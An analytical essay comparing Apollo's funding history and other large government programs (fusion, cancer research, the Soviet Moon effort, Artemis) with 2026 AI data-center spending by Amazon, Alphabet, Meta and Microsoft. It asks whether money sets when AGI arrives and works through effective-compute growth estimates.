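President Kennedy had more doubts about Apollo in private than his speeches suggested. In a White House meeting he taped on November 21, 1962, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that beating the Russians to the Moon should be the agency's top priority. He said the country shouldn't otherwise be spending so much, "because I am not that interested in space." He also complained that the program had wrecked the budget.

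Kennedy tried more than once to turn the Moon race into a joint project with the Soviet Union. He suggested it to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, less than two weeks after asking Congress for the Moon landing. Khrushchev wanted disarmament first. Kennedy repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations on September 20, 1963, and sent NASA a memorandum on cooperation that November, ten days before his death. The Soviet government never committed to a joint program. If it had, Kennedy would have lost the only justification for the cost that he had given Webb, which was beating the Soviets.

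By then the program was in political trouble. On July 13, 1963, the *New York Times* reported in a headline that the lunar program was in crisis. The headline was partly a response to a study that put the odds of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade at about one in ten and ruled out an attempt at acceptable risk before late 1971.

Congress then made its first large cut to NASA's request, providing $5.1 billion for fiscal 1964 instead of about $5.7 billion. That was still about $1.4 billion more than the year before, and Apollo's obligations rose by 59%. The momentary halt in NASA's budget growth that Gisler and Sornette describe in 1963 is probably an error in their table. Their 1963 figure matches the whole agency's appropriation, while their figures from 1964 on cover only the Research and Development account.

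Later presidents had to persuade Congress to fund Apollo every year. Lyndon Johnson wrote in his memoirs that people were wrong to call Apollo a national commitment, since no Congress had promised that the next one would fund it. At the end of 1966, with the Vietnam War and domestic programs competing for funds, the White House surveyed congressional leaders, who wanted to keep Apollo on track and save money on the programs meant to follow it.

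A month or so later, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Senate hearings exposed many defects in the spacecraft, but the committee recommended that NASA continue. Apollo evidently had enough support to continue after a disaster, even while proposals for later programs were failing in routine budgeting.

President Nixon praised the first landing extravagantly but took little interest in the program afterward. Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb, canceled Apollo 18, 19 and 20 to save money. The savings were small compared with the program's cost, because NASA had committed 92% of Apollo's money by June 1970. NASA's fiscal 1974 budget included no money for Apollo.

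### How Apollo lasted on lukewarm support

The most important reason was rivalry with the Soviet Union. Launius argues that Kennedy chose the Moon for hard political reasons, as a substitute for military confrontation, and that the public merely went along. In a later study, whose abstract Cowing (2018) reproduces in *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*, he similarly concludes that public support mattered less than most writers had claimed and that a small base of supporters carried NASA forward.

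NASA also spread its money widely. It paid 80% to 90% of its funds to contractors, largely in the southern and southwestern states, and Webb told Johnson that 20,000 companies had received some of it. A member of Congress who voted against Apollo could be voting against jobs at home. It is plausible that this helped sustain support for the program, but Gisler and Sornette haven't demonstrated it, because they don't compare votes with contracts district by district.

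The deadline helped sustain support for Apollo by making any delay look like a national failure. After Kennedy's assassination, Johnson and Webb could defend the date as Kennedy's wish. Because of the deadline, legislators could also expect the spending to end. Finishing Apollo by 1970 was a much smaller commitment than exploring space indefinitely, which NASA wanted to do next.

Apollo also had lucky timing, because public support for cuts grew while the amount they could save shrank. In the summer of 1965, when a third of the public wanted cuts, NASA had already committed 37% of the program's eventual cost. By early 1969, when 40% wanted them, it had committed around 80%.

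### Was Apollo a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette explain the same history as a "societal bubble", driven by shared over-enthusiasm. They think an interest group deliberately started the Apollo bubble, and enthusiasm then spread by itself. They consider such bubbles useful because societies are normally too cautious to attempt great innovations.

Crowds of hundreds of thousands watched space launches, shops sold large numbers of space toys, and many people expected permanent bases on the Moon and Mars by 2000. Some of those involved accepted serious physical risk. John Stapp, an Air Force researcher, broke bones and damaged his eyesight riding rocket sleds to test how much deceleration a person could survive. The astronaut Gus Grissom, who later died in the Apollo 1 fire, said the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. Congress kept raising the budget until 1966, but interest collapsed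 soon after the first landing.

The evidence about individuals is weak because it doesn't distinguish the Apollo years from any others. Stapp began his research in 1947, well before Apollo. Gisler and Sornette also quote Space Shuttle astronauts from decades later, and concede that these astronauts' attitude to risk hardly differed from the pioneers'. If astronauts accept the same dangers whether budgets are high or low, their courage can't be a symptom of a bubble.

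Gisler and Sornette's treatment of public opinion is worse. They report that support fell from 69% in 1964 to 66% in 1965 and later to 60%. The first figure is the share of people who favored a Moon landing. The other two are the shares who did not want to cut the space budget, so they count people who were content, indifferent or undecided as supporters. Only 16% and then 14% wanted to spend more. Launius's polls give little sign that the public was ever over-enthusiastic.

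The claim of overinvestment also has a problem. Gisler and Sornette say that many of Apollo's innovations cost far more than they returned, but add that the returns may yet turn out to be positive. They make no estimate of either, so it's hard to say how much investment would have been reasonable. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union and might have thought that alone was worth the money.

The bubble thesis holds up better in a narrower form. In 1961, politicians, NASA's managers and contractors reinforced one another's enthusiasm. Johnson collected favorable opinions, lobbied the doubters and presented Kennedy with a near-consensus. If this was a bubble at all, it was limited to a few hundred influential people, and the funding continued for years after some of them had lost their enthusiasm.

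### Cash at the four largest spenders

It is easier to ask whether spending is a bubble for AI than for Apollo, because AI's backers expect a return. The usual measure of how long a company can keep spending is **free cash flow**, the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, though it may still be making a profit.

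Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 30. Press accounts blurred the distinction between twelve-month and quarterly figures. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) opened with a "massive cash burn in the third quarter", and Infobae's *Amazon cayó en bolsa por ventas previstas bajo lo esperado* (2026) gave minus $7.6 billion as the previous quarter's balance. Amazon's (2026) second-quarter results had stated that this figure also covered twelve months. The difference between the two totals implies that Amazon's free cash flow in the third quarter was $34.8 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025.

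The other three companies' figures in the table cover only July to September. The third column shows how much of each company's capital spending its operations paid for, over the same period as its free cash flow figure. Revenue growth is for the third quarter, compared with the same quarter of 2025.

| Company | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Capital spending covered by operations | Growth in total revenue | Growth in cloud revenue |
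|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (twelve months) | −42.4 | 80% | 12% | 39% |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | 82% | 25% | 103% |
| Meta | −2.1 | 94% | 26% | – |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | over 100% | 19% | 48% |

Meta's figures come from its own results (Meta, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow is reported in CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and Microsoft's in CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

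Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow fell by almost as much as Amazon's over the year, from $24.6 billion to minus $9.1 billion. It first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus $5.9 billion, after 22 years on the stock market. Some of the latest shortfall was unusual, because the company paid $5.2 billion for an old European fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell.

Alphabet also borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Together that is four and a half times the quarter's shortfall. The company's $265.1 billion in cash and securities could cover quarterly shortfalls of that size for seven years, so its managers are presumably preparing for larger ones.

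Meta had $82.5 billion in cash and securities. It also announced a new class of nonvoting shares, due in January 2027, which would let it raise money without weakening the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. He holds most of the votes, so other shareholders who dislike his plans can sell their shares but can't outvote him.

The deficits are therefore a choice that most of these companies can afford for some time, and none is about to run out of money. Amazon has recovered from negative free cash flow before. In the twelve months to June 2022 its free cash flow was minus $23.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), but it had risen to $14.8 billion by September 2025. This time, however, spending is still accelerating.

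### Plans for 2027

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that capital spending would be "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion planned for 2026. Alphabet expects a significant increase but has given no number. One investor told CNA that $300 billion could scare the market. Meta intends to keep investing "intensively" but has also given no figure, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

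Microsoft expects to spend $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and still have positive free cash flow for fiscal 2027 as a whole, which ends in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Analysts, however, expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports.

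Unlike the other big builders, Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its current fiscal year and the next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. Lenders have apparently begun to distinguish between borrowers. The cost of insuring debt against default has risen for much of the AI sector, while Microsoft's remains the lowest among the largest technology companies.

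Investors' reactions to AI spending have been more mixed than the headlines suggested. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, and that Amazon's fell about 7% after its results. But Alphabet's search business had also slowed, and Amazon had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings. Microsoft's shares rose, and Meta's rose almost 6% in after-hours trading although its free cash flow was also negative. Investors seem willing to tolerate negative free cash flow if the rest of the business is growing.

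### The revenue that Apollo never had

Unlike Apollo, AI data centers bring in money as soon as customers use them. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $46.0 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. Together they took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft expect to spend about $590 billion on capital projects in 2026. If two thirds goes on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last twenty, the cost spread over those lifetimes is about $75 billion a year, or half of the extra revenue. If the equipment lasts only three years, the cost rises to about $140 billion a year, or nearly all of the extra revenue.

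This is a crude test. The extra revenue came mostly from equipment bought before 2026, and the companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and interest on their debts. But some of the new equipment will improve their own advertising and search businesses, so its value doesn't depend on cloud revenue. The result shows why debates about whether AI is profitable so often turn to how long a chip stays useful.

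Customers have also contracted to spend another $1.8 trillion: $578 billion with Amazon's cloud business, $561 billion with Google Cloud and $677 billion on Microsoft's commercial products, which include ordinary software. Amazon projects that its cloud revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it in two years.

NASA had neither an equivalent nor the corresponding risk. A contract brings in money only if the customer can pay. Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, depend on revenue it hasn't earned yet. Amazon's latest list of new cloud agreements includes OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia, all builders or suppliers in the same boom. If investors became less willing to fund AI, the cloud companies could lose some of their income just when they needed it to replace borrowing.

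### Neighbors and states

Members of Congress competed to have NASA's money spent in their districts. Data centers, by contrast, often meet local opposition because they employ few people once they are running and can raise electricity prices, use scarce water and make noise. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion over roughly the next three months.

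Opponents had stopped only $18 billion of the projects in the first total, and the other $46 billion were running late. Companies can also take a rejected project to another county, so the totals overstate how much computing capacity the country lost. But they do suggest that opposition was growing quickly.

States have mostly tried to control the costs. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff requiring AEP Ohio's large new data center customers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. That same summer, Texas passed a law allowing grid operators to cut off large new users in an emergency. Such rules discourage speculative projects but do not stop a company that has customers and cash. A state that refused grid connections altogether would be a more serious obstacle, although several large states would have to do so to limit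 the national total.

The public's influence on the AI effort is therefore almost the reverse of its influence on Apollo. Voters in the 1960s could have ended the program through Congress but could do little about a particular factory. A town can now refuse a data center, but neither the town nor Congress decides how much Amazon spends.

### What ends each kind of spending

Congress stopped paying for Apollo because the program had achieved its main purpose, which was to put Americans on the Moon before the Russians. The scientific reasons that remained were not enough to keep even three more flights. Success would instead encourage more spending on AI, because a model that does more useful work attracts more customers, and their payments justify more data centers.

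However, even if AI improves as fast as its builders hope, competition could drive prices down so that customers receive most of the benefit and investors receive little. Microsoft is already selling lower-cost models because businesses are struggling with the expense of using AI. Congress never had to consider price competition when it funded the Moon landing.

The companies' older businesses are another weak point, since they still pay for much of the construction. Alphabet's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. Its managers attributed the larger-than-expected slowdown in search advertising to people's greater use of its AI search mode, where the company is still experimenting with advertisements. The boom could end because an AI product weakens the business that funds it.

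AI spending could also stop rising much sooner than Apollo's did. Congress set Apollo's budget once a year, and the program took from fiscal 1967 to fiscal 1973 to run down, but an AI company can postpone next quarter's orders. The five largest spenders kept their combined spending roughly level in 2023 after investors turned against technology shares, but contracts now limit how quickly they could do so again.

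No single decision could end all AI investment, because each company has a different tolerance for deficits and different people to satisfy. Oracle can cap its borrowing while Amazon spends more. But the companies also watch one another, and a manager who keeps building for fear of falling behind has less reason to continue once a rival slows down.

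## Comparisons between large programs: does money set the arrival date?

The Apollo program got the money it needed and landed astronauts on the Moon by its deadline, but governments have also spent heavily on goals they reached late or not at all. The table compares five such efforts with Apollo and the Manhattan Project, the two famous successes that people tend to reason from when they expect today's AI spending to bring AGI soon. Costs are in the prices of the time unless the table gives a year.

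| Program | Money | Date aimed at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion, 1942–46 | 1944 | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
| Apollo | $25.8 billion, 1960–73 | End of the 1960s | Landing in July 1969 |
| Soviet lunar program | 4.5 billion rubles | Before Apollo | Four failed launches, no landing |
| US energy research | $118 billion in 2008 dollars, 1974–2008 | None | No single result to reach |
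| US cancer research | About $1 billion a year by 1980 | 1976, in some supporters' hopes | Death rate rose until 1991 |
| US fusion research | About a quarter of the planned amount in 1990 | 1998 | No power plant |
| Artemis | $105 billion projected, in 2025 dollars | 2024, later 2028 | No landing yet |

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb project overran its budget by far more than its schedule. The first estimate was about $148 million for work from 1942 to 1944. The project ended up costing fifteen times as much, according to Stine, but its scientists tested a bomb only about seven months after the end of 1944.

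The extra money made this possible partly by letting the managers pursue more than one method. They weren't sure which bomb fuel they could produce in quantity, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium reactors in Washington State at the same time. A poorer project would have had to try one and turn to the other if it failed. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check, without knowing what it was for.

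At its peak the project took 1% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, about the same share of the economy as Apollo at its height. (Stine's notes date that peak to 1946. Her two percentages imply that the government was spending about 40% of GDP, which fits the last year of the war much better.)

### Energy and cancer

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the US government greatly increased its energy research. Stine puts the total at $118 billion through 2008, compared with $98 billion for Apollo, both in 2008 dollars. Her Apollo figure is incomplete, though. The full cost is about $130 billion in the same dollars, so energy research cost slightly less than Apollo, and the spending was spread over 35 years. Spending on energy research averaged $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, the same as Stine's average for Apollo.

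No one can say when this energy program succeeded, because it had no single goal. The government wanted clean, affordable and reliable energy, without depending on any one source. Some of the program's larger projects lost their purpose before they could succeed. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body that backed plants too risky for private industry, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell. Federal money also supported early work on solar cells and shale gas, which became large industries decades later.

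The campaign to cure cancer took Apollo as a model. In December 1969 campaigners bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure the disease. They quoted the physician Sidney Farber, who believed that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning it had devoted to the Moon. Some supporters hoped for a cure by the national bicentennial in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in fiscal 1971, the last full fiscal year before the Act, to about $1 billion in 1980, more than doubling after inflation.

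The age-adjusted death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke, though earlier detection and better treatment have also helped. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, had warned that an all-out effort in 1971 would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's law of gravity. Biologists didn't discover until the mid-1970s that some cancer genes are altered versions of normal ones, and the first drugs aimed at the proteins these genes make reached patients around 2000. Research money helped produce those drugs, but much later than Farber had expected.

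### The fusion plan of 1976

Fusion is the most direct test of whether money sets the arrival date, because its planners predicted arrival dates for different budgets. A fusion reactor would join light atoms, as the Sun does, and make electricity from the energy released. The fuel must reach roughly 100 million degrees, and the leading design, the tokamak, holds it in a ring-shaped magnetic field.

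The *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, the Department of Energy's predecessor, described five funding levels, which it called Logics. It gave a date for a demonstration reactor at every level except the lowest.

| Funding level | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Possibly never | – |
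| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | 20.1 |

Going faster was cheaper up to a point, because finishing sooner meant paying for laboratories and their staff for fewer years. These operating costs fell from $10.1 billion under Logic II to $8.3 billion under Logic IV. Logic V was more expensive because it included many more machines. It included nearly $5 billion for alternatives to the tokamak, compared with $2 billion under Logic IV.

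The planners thought the date depended on experimental results as well as money. Within Logic III, good results would bring the reactor forward to 1995, while disappointing ones would delay it until 2005. If the results were bad enough, the planners would have to reassess the tokamak in 1982 and could give no date. Results could therefore move the reactor by ten years under a single funding plan, compared with about fifteen years for the choice between Logics II and V.

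Congress endorsed the goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. President Carter signed it just as the energy crisis was ending, and later administrations never carried it out. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) gives the fusion budget for fiscal 1990 as $318 million. That was about $180 million in 1978 dollars, while Logic III required $746 million for the year and even Logic II required $613 million. At $180 million a year, spending Logic III's total would have taken 86 years.

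The government also never built the series of test reactors that the plan relied on. Congress cut the budget from $365 million in fiscal 1995 to $225 million two years later and shut down the largest American tokamak in 1997. Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later ran an organization that promotes fusion, so he is not a neutral judge of what more money would have achieved. But his budget figures show that the United States spent less than Logic II required, so fusion's failure to arrive by 1998 doesn't refute the plan. The result was close to what the planners had predicted for Logic I.

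Those figures also don't prove the plan was right. In 1979 GAO reported that fusion was still in basic research, and that it was premature to assume scientists had identified all the problems they would meet. If GAO was correct, Logic III's $15.5 billion was the cost of solving the problems known in 1976.

Better-funded parts of fusion research have also run late. The military side of the Department of Energy paid for the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. Dean wrote in 2004 that it was aiming for ignition around 2010, but it took until December 2022 to get more fusion energy from a pellet than the lasers had delivered. ITER, an international tokamak in France, has also been delayed. The European Union pays 45.5% of its construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 9.1% each, according to EPRS (2026),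 the European Parliament's research service. The project grew out of a US–Soviet summit in 1985 and should begin research operation in 2034, World Nuclear Exhibition reports. In November 2025 its governing council called it "somewhat ahead of schedule", but that schedule had replaced one in which the machine would start up in 2025.

The target date for an American demonstration fusion reactor has been postponed repeatedly. In 1990 a government panel proposed 2025, a wait of 35 years, compared with 22 years in 1976. A presidential panel in 1995 still thought 2025 was reasonable if the money came, according to the American Institute of Physics.

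### Fusion in 2026

The National Ignition Facility is still the only machine to have reached net fusion energy, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a blog post from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which hopes to be next. This use of "net" leaves out most of the electricity needed to run the machine. *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, states that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than it consumed.

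But money has returned to fusion, with private companies raising almost $4.5 billion in a year, 70% more than the year before, according to an industry survey reported in Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). In 1976, planners wanted $879 million for fiscal 1988, one of the expensive years in their Logic III plan. Prices have roughly quadrupled since 1978, so that would be about $3.5 billion now, less than investors are putting in. The investment is spread over dozens of companies with competing designs, though, and they have yet to spend much of it.

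About 70% of the fusion companies expect a first commercial plant by the 2030s. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expects to supply the American grid in the early 2030s and warned G20 representatives against "the fallacy that the past is prologue", according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s*. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, told the *Financial Times* that no fusion plant would be connected to the grid within five to ten years. Mumgaard has a point if a lack of money caused the delay, though he also has a company to finance. The 1976 planners' belief that more money would bring fusion sooner will have had a roughly fair test by the late 2030s.

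### The Soviet race to the Moon

The Soviet lunar program had the same goal as Apollo in the same decade. Soviet engineers had already put the first satellite and the first person into space, but they never sent a crew to the Moon.

Money was one reason the Soviet Union did not beat the United States to the Moon. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, the chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that a landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion, and Khrushchev became less interested. The program reportedly cost 4.5 billion rubles, or about $5 billion at the official exchange rate. That would be a fifth of Apollo's cost and an eighth of Korolev's estimate, but the official rate is a poor guide to what a ruble could buy in a Soviet rocket factory. In an interview published by the Federation of American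 Scientists, an analyst of the program says its budget rose until 1963 or 1964 and then stayed almost flat until about 1970. By contrast, Apollo's yearly spending grew by about two thirds between fiscal 1963 and 1966.

The shortage directly affected the N-1, the Soviet counterpart of the Saturn V. Its first stage had 30 engines, and nobody knew how so many would behave together. A test stand large enough to fire the whole stage on the ground would have cost too much and taken too long to build, so the engineers went without one. All four launches between February 1969 and November 1972 failed before the first stage had finished burning. The second rocket destroyed a launch pad less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off.

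Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* also describes problems that more money might not have fixed. Khrushchev approved the landing only in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy's speech. Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, fell out over which propellants to use and eventually refused to be in the same room. Korolev had to rely on a newcomer to rocket engines, while Glushko joined a rival who won approval for a competing Moon rocket in 1967. In *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*, Johnson (1995) considers the failure to perfect the launch vehicles a core cause of the defeat, and also blames political intrigue and the lack of a properly coordinated national effort.

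A single case isn't enough to separate these causes. The Soviet Union could have lost the race because of its late start alone. But the late start doesn't explain why the program still had no working rocket eight years after Khrushchev approved it. Apollo took about eight years to go from approval to landing. The missing test stand probably explains a good part of the Soviet delay.

### Artemis

NASA has spent about $6 billion a year on Artemis since 2017, after adjusting for inflation, and Dreier projects a total of roughly $105 billion by a first landing in 2028. These figures are hard to reconcile, because eleven years at $6 billion comes to only $66 billion. Either spending has to rise very steeply or the larger figure covers more. If the landing happens on time, Artemis will have taken about eleven years, compared with Apollo's eight, and cost a little over a third of what Apollo spent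 up to Apollo 11.

Political leaders tried to speed up NASA's return to the Moon without paying much more. In a March 2019 speech, Vice President Mike Pence moved the planned landing from 2028 to 2024. NASA asked for more than $3 billion for a lander in fiscal 2021, and Congress provided $850 million. The landing is now planned for 2028 again.

NASA (2026) confirmed that date on October 23. It plans to send four astronauts into Earth orbit in 2027 to practice docking with test versions of two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin, and to land a crew on the Moon in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that NASA will decide as late as possible which lander to use. Paying for two landers protects the date, just as paying for two bomb fuels did. NASA also has a rival again, since China plans to land its own astronauts by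 2030.

NASA could build on Apollo's work, so Artemis is a better example of how low funding lengthens a schedule than of how much a landing costs. However, about a fifth of NASA's employees left in 2025, and its civil service workforce is now the smallest since before Kennedy's speech.

### Threat, goal and customer

Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service explains how the Manhattan Project and Apollo differed from energy research in more than budget. Both responded to a foreign threat that politicians could turn into a specific goal, which was to build a bomb before Germany did or land on the Moon before the Soviet Union did. The government was also the customer for both, so neither had to compete in a market as a new energy source does.

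These criteria fit the other cases reasonably well. Fusion had a specific goal, but the threat receded when the oil crisis ended, and electric utilities would have had to buy the reactors. Fear of cancer was strong and lasting, but "cure cancer" covers many diseases with different causes. The Soviet program is harder to explain. It had a rival, a clear goal and a state that paid for everything, but its military backers didn't want the product. In 1965 the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told officers that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not carry them out.

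By these criteria, AI has more in common with energy research than with Apollo, because its goal is vague and its customers are mostly private. But it has an advantage over the energy projects of the 1970s because customers already pay for the unfinished product.

The criteria explain why a government keeps funding a program better than they explain why a technology works. Even if Nixon's cancer campaign had had a more precise goal and a single government buyer, biologists in 1971 still would not have known which genes to study.

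### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember successful programs better than failed ones. Suppose governments run twenty large programs and half succeed. If writers later remember nine of the successes and three of the failures, the success rate will appear to be 75% rather than 50%. People arguing about what large budgets can do rarely mention the program to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which Kennedy canceled two months before his Moon speech, after the government had spent about $1 billion on it over fifteen years.

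Governments can also hide their failures. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge its lunar program until 1989, when a journalist finally got an essay about it past the censors (Siddiqi 2014, *Fighting Each Other*). In 1974, the American newscaster Walter Cronkite concluded that the Russians had never been in the race. Anyone comparing lunar programs at that time would have counted only the American success and missed the Soviet failure.

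A second difficulty is that governments give more money to goals that already look close. President Roosevelt gave final approval for building the bomb in December 1942, the same month that physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. American fusion budgets grew in the 1970s after Soviet scientists announced much better results with the tokamak, according to Dean, although the energy crisis also gave Congress a reason to spend. When early success attracts the money, comparing budgets with outcomes overstates the money's effect, because some of the progress was already under way.

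This is less of a problem for people who treat spending only as a sign that a goal is near. Their argument still requires funders to judge well how near the goal is, and the record on that is mixed. Roosevelt's advisers were right that an atomic bomb was within reach, but Farber was wrong that a cure for cancer was close, even though few people knew the disease better.

Programs can also get more money because they run into trouble. The Manhattan Project's costs rose as its managers learned how hard it was to make the bomb's fuel. If troubled programs tend to get bigger budgets, money will look less effective than it is. There are too few comparable programs to tell which effect is larger.

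Apollo also began much closer to its goal than fusion research did. In 1961 NASA's engineers had rockets that worked on a smaller scale, and they could calculate from the laws of motion how large the next ones had to be. Fusion researchers in 1976 still had to find out how their fuel would behave in machines much bigger than any they had built. The difference in budgets, though large, therefore can't fully explain the difference in results.

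### The case for money

Money still matters. Dreier uses Apollo and Artemis to argue for ample early funding, and his argument is plausible because a program with a fixed budget has to postpone some tasks until it has finished others. The budget then sets the date even when the engineers know exactly what to do.

The Soviet program and fusion research both support his view. The Soviets flew a rocket without testing its first stage, and fusion researchers waited decades for their next large machine. In each case the engineers knew which step came next but could not pay for it. Both accounts are plausible but unproven, because nobody can rerun either program with a larger budget.

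Money can also help resolve some unknowns. Early in the 1960s, some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the Moon's surface. NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years, at a cost of about $12 billion in today's prices, and learned among other things that the surface would support them. Spending could settle that question because NASA knew what to ask and how to find out, while cancer researchers in 1971 didn't yet have the right questions.

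Funding shortages have therefore delayed programs more reliably than extra funding has sped them up. So a collapse in AI investment could well postpone AGI, but doubling investment wouldn't necessarily bring it much closer.

### Does AGI meet the condition?

Funding determines how soon a program reaches its goal if people know what work remains, can divide it among teams, and are waiting mainly for things money can buy. Apollo met these conditions for most of the program, as did the Manhattan Project for about its last two years. Cancer research did not meet them in 1971, and whether fusion research did in 1976 is still disputed.

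The argument that AGI meets the condition starts with a finding from about 2020 that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing used to train it. If further increases are enough to reach AGI, most of the remaining work is to build chips, power plants and data centers and to fix problems as they appear. Much of the research also divides easily, since a laboratory can test many variations of a method at once. The field would then be on the runway, in Levin and Maas's terms.

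The argument against is that nobody knows how low those errors must fall, or whether lowering them is enough. A model might predict text extremely well and still be unable to learn a new job over several months, as a person does. If that ability depends on an idea no one has had yet, more data centers might help researchers look for the idea, but no one could predict when they would find it. Fusion researchers could at least calculate the temperature, density and confinement time a reactor needed, and they still don't have a power plant, even though they improved confinement several-million-fold over two decades.

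A detailed plan would help settle whether money sets the arrival date, though not completely. NASA's June 1961 study divided the lunar mission into 1,200 tasks. The fusion planners listed 21 areas of physics and engineering, each with four stages of testing, but three years later GAO doubted that anyone had found all the problems. No AI company has published a comparable list for AGI, so outsiders can't judge how much work remains.

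On present evidence, money largely determines when companies can train the next, larger model, because they know how and mostly need equipment. The evidence that money determines when AGI arrives is much weaker. It is somewhat stronger under OpenAI's definition, because developers can test models on economically valuable work one job at a time and leave the hardest jobs for later. Under Levin and Maas's stricter definition, a single unsolved problem could delay AGI however much the companies spend.

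## Models of progress: from money and compute to a date

Forecasters who use spending to predict when AGI will arrive usually compare the computing needed to train it with the computing that the richest developers can devote to one training run. In these models, developers can afford to train AGI once the available computing reaches the amount needed. Higher spending helps increase the available computing.

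### Effective compute

Computer scientists count computing work in floating-point operations, or **FLOP**, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. **Effective compute** allows for this by multiplying the amount of computing by the efficiency of the training methods. Its growth over a year is

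growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a developer doubles its spending, each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing, and better methods double what can be done with a given amount of computing. Effective compute then grows 5.2-fold. If spending stays flat, effective compute still grows 2.6-fold.

The four largest spenders' capital expenditure is about 2.3% of US GDP in 2026, after growing by a little over 75% in a year. If it keeps growing by 75% a year while GDP grows by 5% (before adjusting for inflation), its share of GDP would be multiplied by 1.75/1.05, or about 1.67, each year. The share would reach 3.8% in 2027, 6.4% in 2028 and 10.6% in 2029, when the companies would spend about $3.9 trillion.

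Growth at that pace can't last much longer. All private fixed investment in the United States, including houses, factories and vehicles, is roughly 17% of GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter's figures. If four companies' spending reached 10% of GDP, it would equal well over half of that amount.

Suppose spending reaches 10% and then grows only with GDP. The table shows how effective compute changes if the price of computing halves every two and a half years. It uses two rates of algorithmic progress, one measured recently (3.0 times a year) and one that forecasters assumed in 2020 (1.3 times a year).

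| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Spending growth | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 times | 75% | 6.9 times | 14 months |
| 3.0 times | 5% | 4.2 times | 19 months |
| 1.3 times | 75% | 3.0 times | 25 months |
| 1.3 times | 5% | 1.8 times | 47 months |

The ceiling on spending adds five months to the time each tenfold increase takes if algorithmic progress is fast, and nearly two years if it is slow. But algorithmic progress may itself depend on spending, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which need chips. A ceiling could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, moving the field from the second row toward the fourth.

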